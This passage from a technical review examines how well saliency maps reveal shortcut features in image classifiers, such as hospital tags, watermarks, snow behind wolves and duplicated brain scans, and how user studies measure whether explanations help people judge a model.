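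The shortcuts made an ordinary network much worse at detecting disease. Its AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.93 when site and disease were not linked, but 0.70 when the link was reversed. For pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.20, far worse than guessing.

The next table gives each method's average over ten training runs when the link reversed. Overlap is the intersection over union between the marked region and the brightest pixels of an integrated-gradients map.

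| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff improved the AUC more than any other method, yet its maps overlapped least with the experts' boxes. On the heart task, its overlap was 0.58, well above the 0.42 of an ordinary network trained without the shortcut. But that network had an AUC of 0.93 and ActDiff only 0.73, so choosing between the two by their maps would mean choosing the one with the lower AUC.

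Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and overlap is about 0.5 for the heart and −0.1 for pneumonia. Six points are too few to distinguish either value from zero, but Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship across the individual training runs. They also compared average maps of correct and wrong predictions, and saw an obvious difference for the crosses but no clear pattern in the X-rays.

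The experiment tests maps more harshly than everyday use would. GradMask trains the network directly on its gradient map, so a better map may show only that the network has learned to produce one. On the heart task, no method raised the AUC by more than 0.07, so there was little improvement for the maps to reflect. The marked region may also contain traces of the site or the beam direction, and the map of a network that uses them would still fall inside the region. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, as well as their small samples and large shifts. Their results are strong evidence against judging a medical network by how well its map fits an expert's outline, but weaker evidence against using a map to look for a suspicious feature.

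### When the map points to the shoulder

The maps did contain a hint of overfitting. When site and disease were linked, the ordinary heart network's maps, averaged over many images, highlighted the patients' shoulders more. In 2018, Zech and colleagues had reported that a network trained on X-rays from more than one site often gave importance to the shoulder. Viviano and colleagues cite this work, and DeGrave and colleagues' work on shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, as partly attributing poor results at other sites to such features.

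Viviano and colleagues' evidence that the network depended on the site came from the reversed test set. The saliency map identified the shoulder as a possible location of the site information, but did not establish that the information was there. After masked training, the maps highlighted the shoulders even more, yet the networks' average AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.77. If bright shoulders were a reliable measure of dependence on the site, the AUC should have fallen.

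The COVID-19 network that used printed characters is a more convincing case, because the researchers edited images to confirm what the saliency map suggested. A similar test for the shoulders would be to swap them between X-rays from the two sites and record how the scores change.

### Brain scans that leaked into the test set

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, used saliency maps to argue that networks had not memorised their training images. They examined public collections of brain scans used to train tumour classifiers. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. The researchers could trace 201 of the test images to a patient, and for 192 of these, the training set contained another scan of the same patient.

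When Vangala and colleagues removed the duplicates, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose by 0.009 on average across nine network designs, although one would expect duplicates to inflate the test score. They also compared Grad-CAM and SHAP maps of the duplicated images with maps of the rest. They reasoned that the maps should differ if the networks had memorised the duplicated scans, because a network needs no anatomy to recognise a memorised scan. On average, 29.1% of the importance lay outside the brain for duplicated images and 28.1% for the others. They concluded that memorisation did not drive the results.

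The maps cannot support this conclusion. A network can memorise a scan by the exact pattern of folds in the brain, and its map would then highlight areas inside the brain. The networks trained on shuffled labels had memorised everything, yet several methods still highlighted the digit. The comparison group also has leakage, because removing duplicates leaves other scans of the same patients.

The small difference is also uncertain, because the shares varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 19.4 and 14.9 percentage points. Vangala and colleagues do not state how many images the two averages cover. If the averages cover all 460 duplicated and 1,140 other images, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 3 points. With only 50 images in each group, it would be about −6 to 8 points.

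The stable score is inconclusive, because the duplicated images may be harder than the others and memorisation may make up for that. Vangala and colleagues tried to rule this out with two models that had never trained on these collections, but their results conflicted. One model scored 3.5 percentage points higher on the duplicated images than on the others, and the other scored 10.1 points lower. A more direct test would be to remove the duplicates of these 460 images from the training set, retrain the networks, and see whether they do worse on the 460 images.

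The researchers also take the 28% as a sign that the networks use traces of where a scan came from. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the picture lies outside the brain. If the brain filled 60% of the picture, a map that spread importance evenly would put 40% of it outside. Software outlined the brain by keeping the largest connected bright area, which may leave out dark tissue, and Grad-CAM's coarse cells can extend past any outline.

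A simple program provided better evidence that the source reveals the diagnosis. Using only properties of the image files, such as their size and dimensions, it distinguished tumours from healthy brains with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best network. The networks were not given these file properties, so the result shows that a shortcut was available but not that the networks used it. Testing them on tumours and healthy brains from the same source would help to settle whether they did.

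### Maps of the training images

All these maps explain an image by its own pixels, so they cannot show a feature that the image lacks. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead map the training images that influenced a prediction. For each image, they compute how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the error, written as a list of derivatives $g$. They then compare a training image with a test image:

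$$s = \frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert}.$$

A small training step on the first image should reduce the error on the second if $s$ is positive and increase it if $s$ is negative. For a network with two parameters, the lists $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ give $s = 24/25 = 0.96$. The derivative of $s$ with respect to each pixel of the training image shows which parts of that image affect $s$ most.

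To demonstrate the method, the researchers added a red square to training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network came to rely on the square and misclassified many ordinary sheep as cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified photograph, because there was no square to highlight. The new method found training photographs of sheep with the square and highlighted the square. It might similarly help explain why a model misclassifies a gila woodpecker at a garden feeder, when the photograph lacks the cactus that the model relies on to recognize the species.

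Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter. They took 1,000 pairs, each made up of a test image and an influential image that the network had not yet trained on. For each pair, they trained the network for one step on the influential image, keeping only some of its pixels. With the top 10% of pixels, the error on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. With 70% of the pixels, the difference was no longer clear. This supports the maps as a guide to the next training step, but it is less direct evidence about what the network had already learned. The result is also less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent pairs, because these pairs share only 50 test images.

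The sheep example doesn't show that the method is generally better than ordinary saliency maps. The researchers compared it with a Grad-CAM map of a photograph without the square, and Grad-CAM might have highlighted the square in a training photograph. The method also requires the training images, which users may not have if the model comes from another company.

Training feature attribution would not settle the question about the brain scans either. Two nearly identical images with the same label produce nearly identical derivatives, so $s$ is close to 1 whether or not the network has memorised one of them.

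### What a map adds to a test set

A held-out test set is better than saliency maps for detecting memorisation, provided its images are really new. For medical scans, that means keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split.

A held-out set from the same source can completely fail to reveal a shortcut. Viviano and colleagues repeated their experiments with validation images that had the same link between site and disease as the training images. The ordinary heart network had an AUC of 0.96 on these images but 0.64 on test images with the link reversed. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.92 and 0.37. They recommend taking validation images from a different environment, which works even if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

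An external test set helps only if it breaks the link between traces of an image's origin and its class. Vangala and colleagues tested their tumour classifiers on a second collection after removing all images that overlapped with the first, and balanced accuracy fell by only 0.03 on average. But the second collection was one of the sources for the first, so the remaining images may share the same traces.

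A saliency map can help the user choose external images. If it highlights the cactus, the user knows to collect images of gila woodpeckers at feeders and other birds on cacti, rather than more photographs from another website that may contain the same cacti. A map can also suggest why a network did badly on an external set, which the score alone cannot do. The external test is still needed even if the map highlights the bird.

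## Finding a shortcut that nobody has pointed out

A practitioner who already suspects that the classifier relies on the cactus can test this by editing photographs. Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned is harder, because the practitioner has to notice something odd in a handful of maps. A well-known experiment with wolves and huskies suggests that people can do this.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

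Ribeiro and colleagues trained a faulty classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a simple classifier to the early-layer outputs of a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, this classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

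The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and said whether they trusted it to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature, and the majority decided.

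| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore named the snow only after they had seen the explanations.

The choice of photographs made the students' task easier. The classifier got eight of the ten right, but it mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Someone testing the snow hypothesis would look for these two photographs, and the students received both without searching. That probably explains why 12 of them suspected the snow from the predictions alone. If all ten photographs had been typical, a sound classifier would have given the same ten answers. The explanations might still have highlighted the snow, but the students would have had no error to explain. The practitioners in the bird study often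 overlooked wrong features when the predictions were correct.

However, looking at a classifier's errors is not always enough to find a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many mistakes of a newsgroup classifier and still did not notice the serious problems in its data.

The experiment had no control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look or from the hint in being asked the same question again. Every student also judged a faulty classifier, so we don't know how many would have found fault with a sound one.

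### Three planted signals

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty models with sound ones. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. Each faulty network had learned to connect one class with a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the signal marked children before puberty. The researchers used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on a signal.

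They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Maps it compares | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | A user who knows about the signal can confirm it |
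| Cause for concern | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an image without the signal | Nothing in the map warns the user |
| False alarm | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an image with the signal | A sound network looks faulty |
| False alarm, second version | The sound network's map of an image with the signal, and the ideal map | The map highlights a signal that the network does not use |

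The researchers tested input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. These are the scores for SmoothGrad, the method in the bird study.

| Measure | Tag, hand X-rays | Tag, dogs | Blur, hand X-rays | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
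| False alarm, second version | 0.53 | 0.73 | not reported | not reported |

A user who knew about the tag could confirm from the maps that the network relied on it. The blur was harder to confirm this way, because the maps barely resembled the blurred region even when the network relied on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, a score of 0.39 means that the two networks' maps look only weakly alike. Their conclusion may still be right, because two sound networks can also produce quite different maps, though the tables do not include that comparison. An unusual pattern over the wrist bones also does not suggest a hospital tag.

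Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores for the tag (0.76 to 0.88) but also the highest cause-for-concern scores (0.64 to 0.75). That fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when researchers randomise a network's weights.

The false alarms are more worrying. On dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps from sound networks matched the ideal map almost as well (0.73) as maps from networks that relied on the tag (0.76). With input gradients, the sound networks scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A user who sees the tag highlighted in the map of a dog photograph therefore learns very little about whether the network uses it.

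Methods that find concepts automatically may miss a shortcut the user doesn't know about. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the step in which ACE cuts images into pieces, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people, some of them forewarned

The same researchers asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

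| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who did not know about the shortcuts, since none led them to reject the faulty model. But the medians suggest that some explanations made these people hesitate. Without explanations, their median rating was 4 for both models. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating for the faulty model was 3, and the researchers mark both results as statistically significant. Even so, a 3 would be unlikely to stop a company from deploying the model.

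The warning did not change the median ratings of people with SmoothGrad maps. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a low rating does not prove that someone had identified the tag.

### Images that do not contain the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues describe two ways someone could find a shortcut by inspecting maps one at a time. The person can look at an image that contains the shortcut and see that the map highlights it, or look at an image without it and notice something wrong with the map. In both cases, the map must explain the class associated with the shortcut. If the bird classifier still recognises a goldfinch on a cactus, its map for "goldfinch" may leave the cactus dark, while its map for "gila woodpecker" would highlight it.

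A simple model shows why images without the shortcut may be useless. Let $b(x)$ be the evidence from the bones in an X-ray, and let $m(x)$ be the response of a tag detector inside the network. A sound and a faulty network might have the scores

$$S_{\text{sound}}(x) = b(x), \qquad S_{\text{faulty}}(x) = b(x) + 3\max\big(0,\; m(x)-0.5\big).$$

When the image contains a tag, $m(x)$ is 1 and the faulty network's score rises by 1.5. Without a tag, $m(x)$ might be 0.1, which makes the second term zero. The term stays zero if a pixel changes slightly or a grey square covers part of the hand, so the two networks have identical gradient and occlusion maps for every X-ray without a tag.

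Adding more X-rays without the tag, even ten thousand of them, does not help a user discover it. This can easily happen when a hospital checks a purchased model on its own X-rays, which do not carry the tag of the hospital that supplied the training images.

Real networks don't follow these formulas exactly. A network that can rely on a tag may learn less about bones, so its maps of untagged hands may differ from those of a network that doesn't use the tag. It is unclear whether anyone could use this difference to find the shortcut.

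### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the difference is usable in principle. They first criticise the similarity measures. In a toy task, they compared ideal maps, which highlight the shortcut whenever the model uses it, with maps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it hardly separated the two.

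Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained another network to classify a single explanation as coming from a faulty or a sound network. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind for training and from the other 30 of each kind for testing. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's test accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

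The signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients, the program did well even on images without the signal. For flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, it was right on 84 to 90% of images of the class that went with the signal and 59 to 69% of images of other classes. For three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time on both.

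This refutes the strong claim that maps of clean images contain no information about an unknown shortcut, but it does not solve the practitioner's problem. The program learned from networks that relied on the signal it was meant to detect, in the same task, so the people who trained it already knew the shortcut. Someone who could train 100 sound networks for comparison would have little reason to use the faulty one. Cardozo and colleagues also point out that people often cannot see the information in the maps.

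The program may also have detected something other than reliance on the signal. The researchers tuned the faulty networks' training to make them rely on the signal as strongly as possible, which could change the general texture of their maps. Near-perfect accuracy on images of unrelated classes would fit that explanation. A test with several shortcuts, including one left out of the program's training, would be closer to what a practitioner needs.

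### A bright corner with nothing in it

Sometimes a person could see the trace too. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook that an AI model wrote under his direction, trained a small network to distinguish cats from cars in tiny photographs. Every training photograph of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network classified 98% of test images correctly with the square and 63% without it. A network trained on photographs without the square scored 83.5% with it and 86.5% without it.

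The test was whether the brightest point of each map fell inside the marker's 25 pixels, about 2% of the image.

| Network and test images | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sound network, images with the marker | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty network, images with the marker | 96% | 100% |
| Faulty network, images without the marker | 56% | 92% |

In most images without a marker, Grad-CAM therefore pointed to an ordinary corner. A user who saw this repeatedly would have good reason to ask what the network had learned to detect there. Unlike the tag detector in the formulas above, which did not respond to small changes in a clean image, this network evidently responded to the corner even when it held no marker.

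The result depends on a marker that is always in the same place. A cactus can appear anywhere in a photograph, so its absence has no particular location. The result also comes from one small network with 300 training images per class, and the book gives no figure for the sound network on clean images. In an example from Bacha and George, by contrast, the Grad-CAM map of a sheep without the planted red square mainly highlighted the sheep. The two demonstrations are too small to show which outcome is more common.

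### Artefacts that the maps miss

Even when the image contains the shortcut, only a modest share of the highlighting may fall on it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) measured this share in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using networks that had to rely on a planted artefact. For photographs of two similar bird species, they kept each label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of $r$ and $1-r$, so at $r = 0.5$ it can do no better than guess.

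The researchers next added an artefact to every image with one of the two new labels. It could be a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels. A network that still gets 95% of test images right must be using the artefact. If $F$ is the region where the artefact can appear and $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$, the share

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

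should be close to 1.

Of the 100 networks, 70 passed the 95% mark, but no method consistently placed close to 100% of the importance inside the region for them. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a map with random values would score 40%. At 69%, the average pixel inside the region is more than three times as bright as the average pixel outside, which a user might well notice. But the results depended strongly on the type of artefact, and a user who does not know the type cannot know how far to trust the map.

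Maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label, and that evidence is hard to highlight. Methods such as LIME can hide a watermark but cannot easily add one. In the bird study, the same problem would arise if the model predicted "hairy woodpecker" because there was no cactus.

Brightness is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on an artefact. As training went on and the networks became more accurate, they must have relied more on the artefacts, but only SHAP with the watermark showed a consistent rise in brightness. Similarly, when Hinns and Martens raised the share of watermarked zebras in the training set above 25%, the accuracy gap between clean and watermarked images widened sharply, but the watermark's average rank among the regions only moved from about 2.3 to 1.5.

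Zhou and colleagues also varied the visibility of the artefacts, for example by printing watermarks in letters 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP gave more importance to larger watermarks, but users need the most help with artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

### Watermarks that the model does not use

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms more closely. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on no training images in the third. All the networks then classified the same test images with and without the watermark, and the researchers used five methods to generate maps.

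The networks from the 80/20 condition had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks from the 50/50 condition scored 0.89 on both.

The maps highlighted the watermark in every condition. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. More than 45% of the variation in this ratio was explained by whether the test image had a watermark, and at most 3% by whether the watermark had been linked to a class in training. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. The watermark also received much less importance when the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had small values.

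Some of this highlighting may be faithful to the model. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had one, so the watermark affected their scores. Networks from the 50/50 condition may use the watermark as a suppressor variable, to subtract its effect from the fur beneath it. But a user who took the highlighted watermark for a shortcut would be wrong in both cases.

The methods included layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings that had revealed the copyright tag on horse photographs. A tag that is bright in a heatmap is thus weak evidence of a shortcut, and users should add or remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes before concluding that the model relies on it.

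The maps for Birchfield's sound network never peaked on the marker, but that does not necessarily contradict this finding, because the two tests measure different things. A region can receive more importance than average without containing the brightest point. Clark and colleagues also did not test Grad-CAM.

These experiments used convolutional networks, as did those of Zhou and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) searches for shortcuts in these models. The figures for convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares 13 saliency methods on both kinds of network, points out that each family of methods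 relies on assumptions about a network's structure that do not hold for modern transformers.

### When inspection can find a shortcut

People are most likely to find a shortcut by inspection if it is visible, occupies a limited part of the image, appears in the images they inspect, and strikes them as odd. The planted shortcuts differ in how well they meet these conditions.

| Shortcut | Visible | In a limited area | In the inspected images | Odd to the reader |
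|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | Yes | Partly | In about half of the ten | Yes |
| Hospital tag | Yes | Yes | Only if they come from that hospital | Yes |
| Blurred background | Barely | No | Only if they have the same blur | Only if the reader notices it |
| Cactus | Yes | Yes | Only if the sample is not all feeders and gardens | Depends on the reader |
| Red plumage of the pine grosbeak | Yes | Yes | In males | No, it belongs to the bird |

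Expertise can make a shortcut harder to notice. Someone who knows that gila woodpeckers nest in cacti may find a highlighted cactus reassuring, while someone who knows nothing about birds may wonder why the model relies on a plant. Evaluations with simulated users can miss this difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to product reviews, and their simulated user distrusted each one as soon as it appeared in an explanation. LIME did well in that test, but real users have to work out for themselves which features are meaningless.

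Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their saliency method beforehand in a dry run, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it. The findings on false alarms suggest also running the method on a model that does not use the feature. A dry run with a cactus, a tag and a blurred background would show which of the three the method can reveal, but developers cannot test for a kind of shortcut they have not thought of.

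## How accurate people's conclusions from explained images are

The think-aloud sessions with practitioners showed which mistakes people make, but not how much the saliency maps helped. Controlled studies measure this better. Most give explanations to only some participants, then score everyone's answers against the model's actual behaviour.

### Predicting the model's answer to a new image

Someone who knows what a classifier relies on should be able to predict its answer to a new photograph. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG network that detected 20 kinds of objects would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs.

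For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images with the model's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw maps of these images, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the photograph itself, so participants had to apply what they had learned from other images, as people do when they form a hypothesis about a class.

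People with maps got 60.7% of the predictions right, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The gain of 5.6 points (95% interval roughly 0 to 11) is less than one more correct prediction for every 14 photographs, and about half a standard deviation of the participants' scores. Showing people the model's class scores made no significant difference.

Even the 60.7% is a poor result. The model reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 test photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not know this, but they had seen the model fail on half of the examples. They still expected it to be right on 67.3% of the test photographs, and it was right on only 42.9%.

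Participants predicted 79.4% of the model's correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the people with maps. If so, the maps helped people almost only in predicting the model's errors, especially misses, which people without maps would have predicted about 30% of the time. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare these outcomes.

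Participants also listed the features they thought the model used. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones that a map can highlight on or near the animal, such as its ears or fur, compared with 54.6% without maps. For horses, people with maps named the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and the background and colour less often, than people without maps.

Maps changed people's beliefs about the model much more than they improved their predictions. The maps accounted for about 30% of the variation between participants in the kind of feature named, but only 6% of the variation in correct predictions. Nobody tested whether legs or colour mattered to this network, so we can't tell which group's list was more accurate. If the network relied on colour or contrast, the maps would have misled people.

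### Explaining the image in question

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) found a much larger gain when people also had an explanation of the test image. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would classify each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Everyone received basic facts about the network, such as its accuracy.

One group saw nothing else. A second group saw global explanations, which scored how much each of six concepts, such as "striped" and "horse shape", generally contributes to the "zebra" prediction. The third group saw these plus a local score for each concept in each test picture. The scores came from a method that combines TCAV with integrated gradients.

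| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

Global explanations did not help and may have done slight harm (p = 0.03 before correction for multiple comparisons). One reason may be that a general statement about a model is rarely enough to predict how it will classify a particular image. Someone who knows that a model relies on cacti still doesn't know whether a small cactus in the corner of one photograph is enough. The researchers had also picked many borderline pictures by hand, which made general knowledge even less useful.

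People who saw local scores did about 1.7 standard deviations better than people without any explanation, but the scores may have revealed the answer. For example, all six concept scores were zero for a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which the network did not classify as a zebra. A participant could read the zeros as "not a zebra" without having learned anything about stripes. Some participants wondered whether they could trust zeros this way. The gain was also small and not significant for pictures that the network got wrong, where people averaged 74% with local scores and 68% without. Because no group saw only local scores, the study does not show whether the global scores contributed anything.

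### Naming the feature behind a class

The researchers who introduced TCAV asked people to draw the kind of conclusion that practitioners draw from a few maps. They trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption printed in each picture. The caption always named the right class for one network and was a random word for another. When tested on pictures without captions, the networks still recognised cabs well, so they must have relied mainly on the cab for that class.

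Fifty online workers each looked at maps from one of these two networks. They saw four pictures of a class, each with its map, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and said how confident they were. Each worker did this for all three classes and for two types of map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

Using the maps, workers identified the more important feature only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval for the 300 judgements is about 46 to 58%, even if all are treated as independent. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more than the image to the network trained with correct captions, and they saw no clear difference for the network trained with random captions.

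Whenever one type of map led people to the right feature, the other type did not. A practitioner's conclusion about the cactus could likewise depend on which software produced the map.

### When the map is ideal

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether unreliable maps are the only reason people draw wrong conclusions. They recruited 42 people with some machine learning experience and compared SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM with a stand-in for perfect maps: synthetic maps that the researchers drew by simple rules to make the right answer visible.

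In one task, participants compared two models for detecting buses and trains, one trained with correct labels and the other with mislabelled images, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After 32 examples, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each new image. The ideal map highlighted a vehicle if the model reported a bus or train, and some other object if it did not. In the other task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer after someone blurred part of the image.

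Some participants saw maps only with the examples, while others saw them with the test images too.

| Maps | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test images | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test images | 66.7% | 58.3% |
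| Ideal, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal, examples and test images | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of these results differs significantly from the result without maps after correction for multiple comparisons, but each row covers only about six people. With ideal maps on all images, the gain in choosing a model was 7.8 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 21. That interval treats each person's answers as independent, so it may be too narrow. A useful gain therefore remains possible. Ideal maps did not make the task easy, though, since people still got about a quarter of the answers wrong when the highlighting always indicated which model was right.

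Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but their evidence comes from one task and one kind of map. When people chose between models, an important fact was that one model mistook cars for buses or trains. Judging by the percentages, 1 of 6 people without maps mentioned this, as did 3 of 24 with real maps and 5 of 12 with ideal maps. These numbers are too small to rule out chance.

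The blur task produced a clearer result in the opposite direction. If the model detected no bus or train in the original image, blurring the image did not change its answer. Five of the 6 people without maps noticed this, but only 3 of the 24 with real maps and 4 of the 12 with ideal maps did. The difference between people with real maps and people with none is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). The maps seem to have distracted people from a pattern they could have seen in the answers alone. One person with Grad-CAM maps, for example, thought the model had trouble with vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees. Similarly, a user who studies which part of the cactus is brightest might overlook that the model never predicts "gila woodpecker" for an image without a cactus.

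### Hypotheses from groups of errors

Practitioners also form hypotheses by looking through a model's errors without maps. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often such hypotheses are right. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of image in each group on which an object detector does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Each student wrote 12 hypotheses, for a total of 180.

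The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that fitted each description and calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on the class} - \text{accuracy on images that fit the description}.$$

The researchers counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share of correct hypotheses depended on how the researchers had selected the 20 photographs.

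| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the model's errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| DOMINO | 73% | 6.8 points |

PlaneSpot and DOMINO are programs that group similar images on which a model often fails. Only DOMINO's groups did significantly better than randomly chosen errors, which resemble what a practitioner sees when looking through a model's mistakes one by one.

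The students also marked which of the 20 photographs fitted their description. Hypotheses that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Among the hypotheses from the two programs, 60% of those that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Suppose, for example, that a model correctly classifies 80% of all gila woodpeckers, and also 80% of the 200 photographed at garden feeders. The 40 errors at feeders could fill two groups of 20. A user who sees either group will conclude that the model fails at feeders, and that description will fit every photograph in the group. But the model does just as well at feeders as elsewhere, so the gap is zero. To discover this, the user would need to see the 160 feeder photographs that the model classified correctly.

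People also drew different conclusions from the same photographs. Three students looked at each of the 40 groups from the two programs. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for 25% of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30%. One participant wanted to retrieve other images to check a description, which the study did not allow. The study used no saliency maps, so it cannot show whether maps would have improved the hypotheses.

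### When maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% at least one result with no effect. The percentages overlap because one study can report several results. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

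The usefulness of maps depended mainly on what people had to find out.

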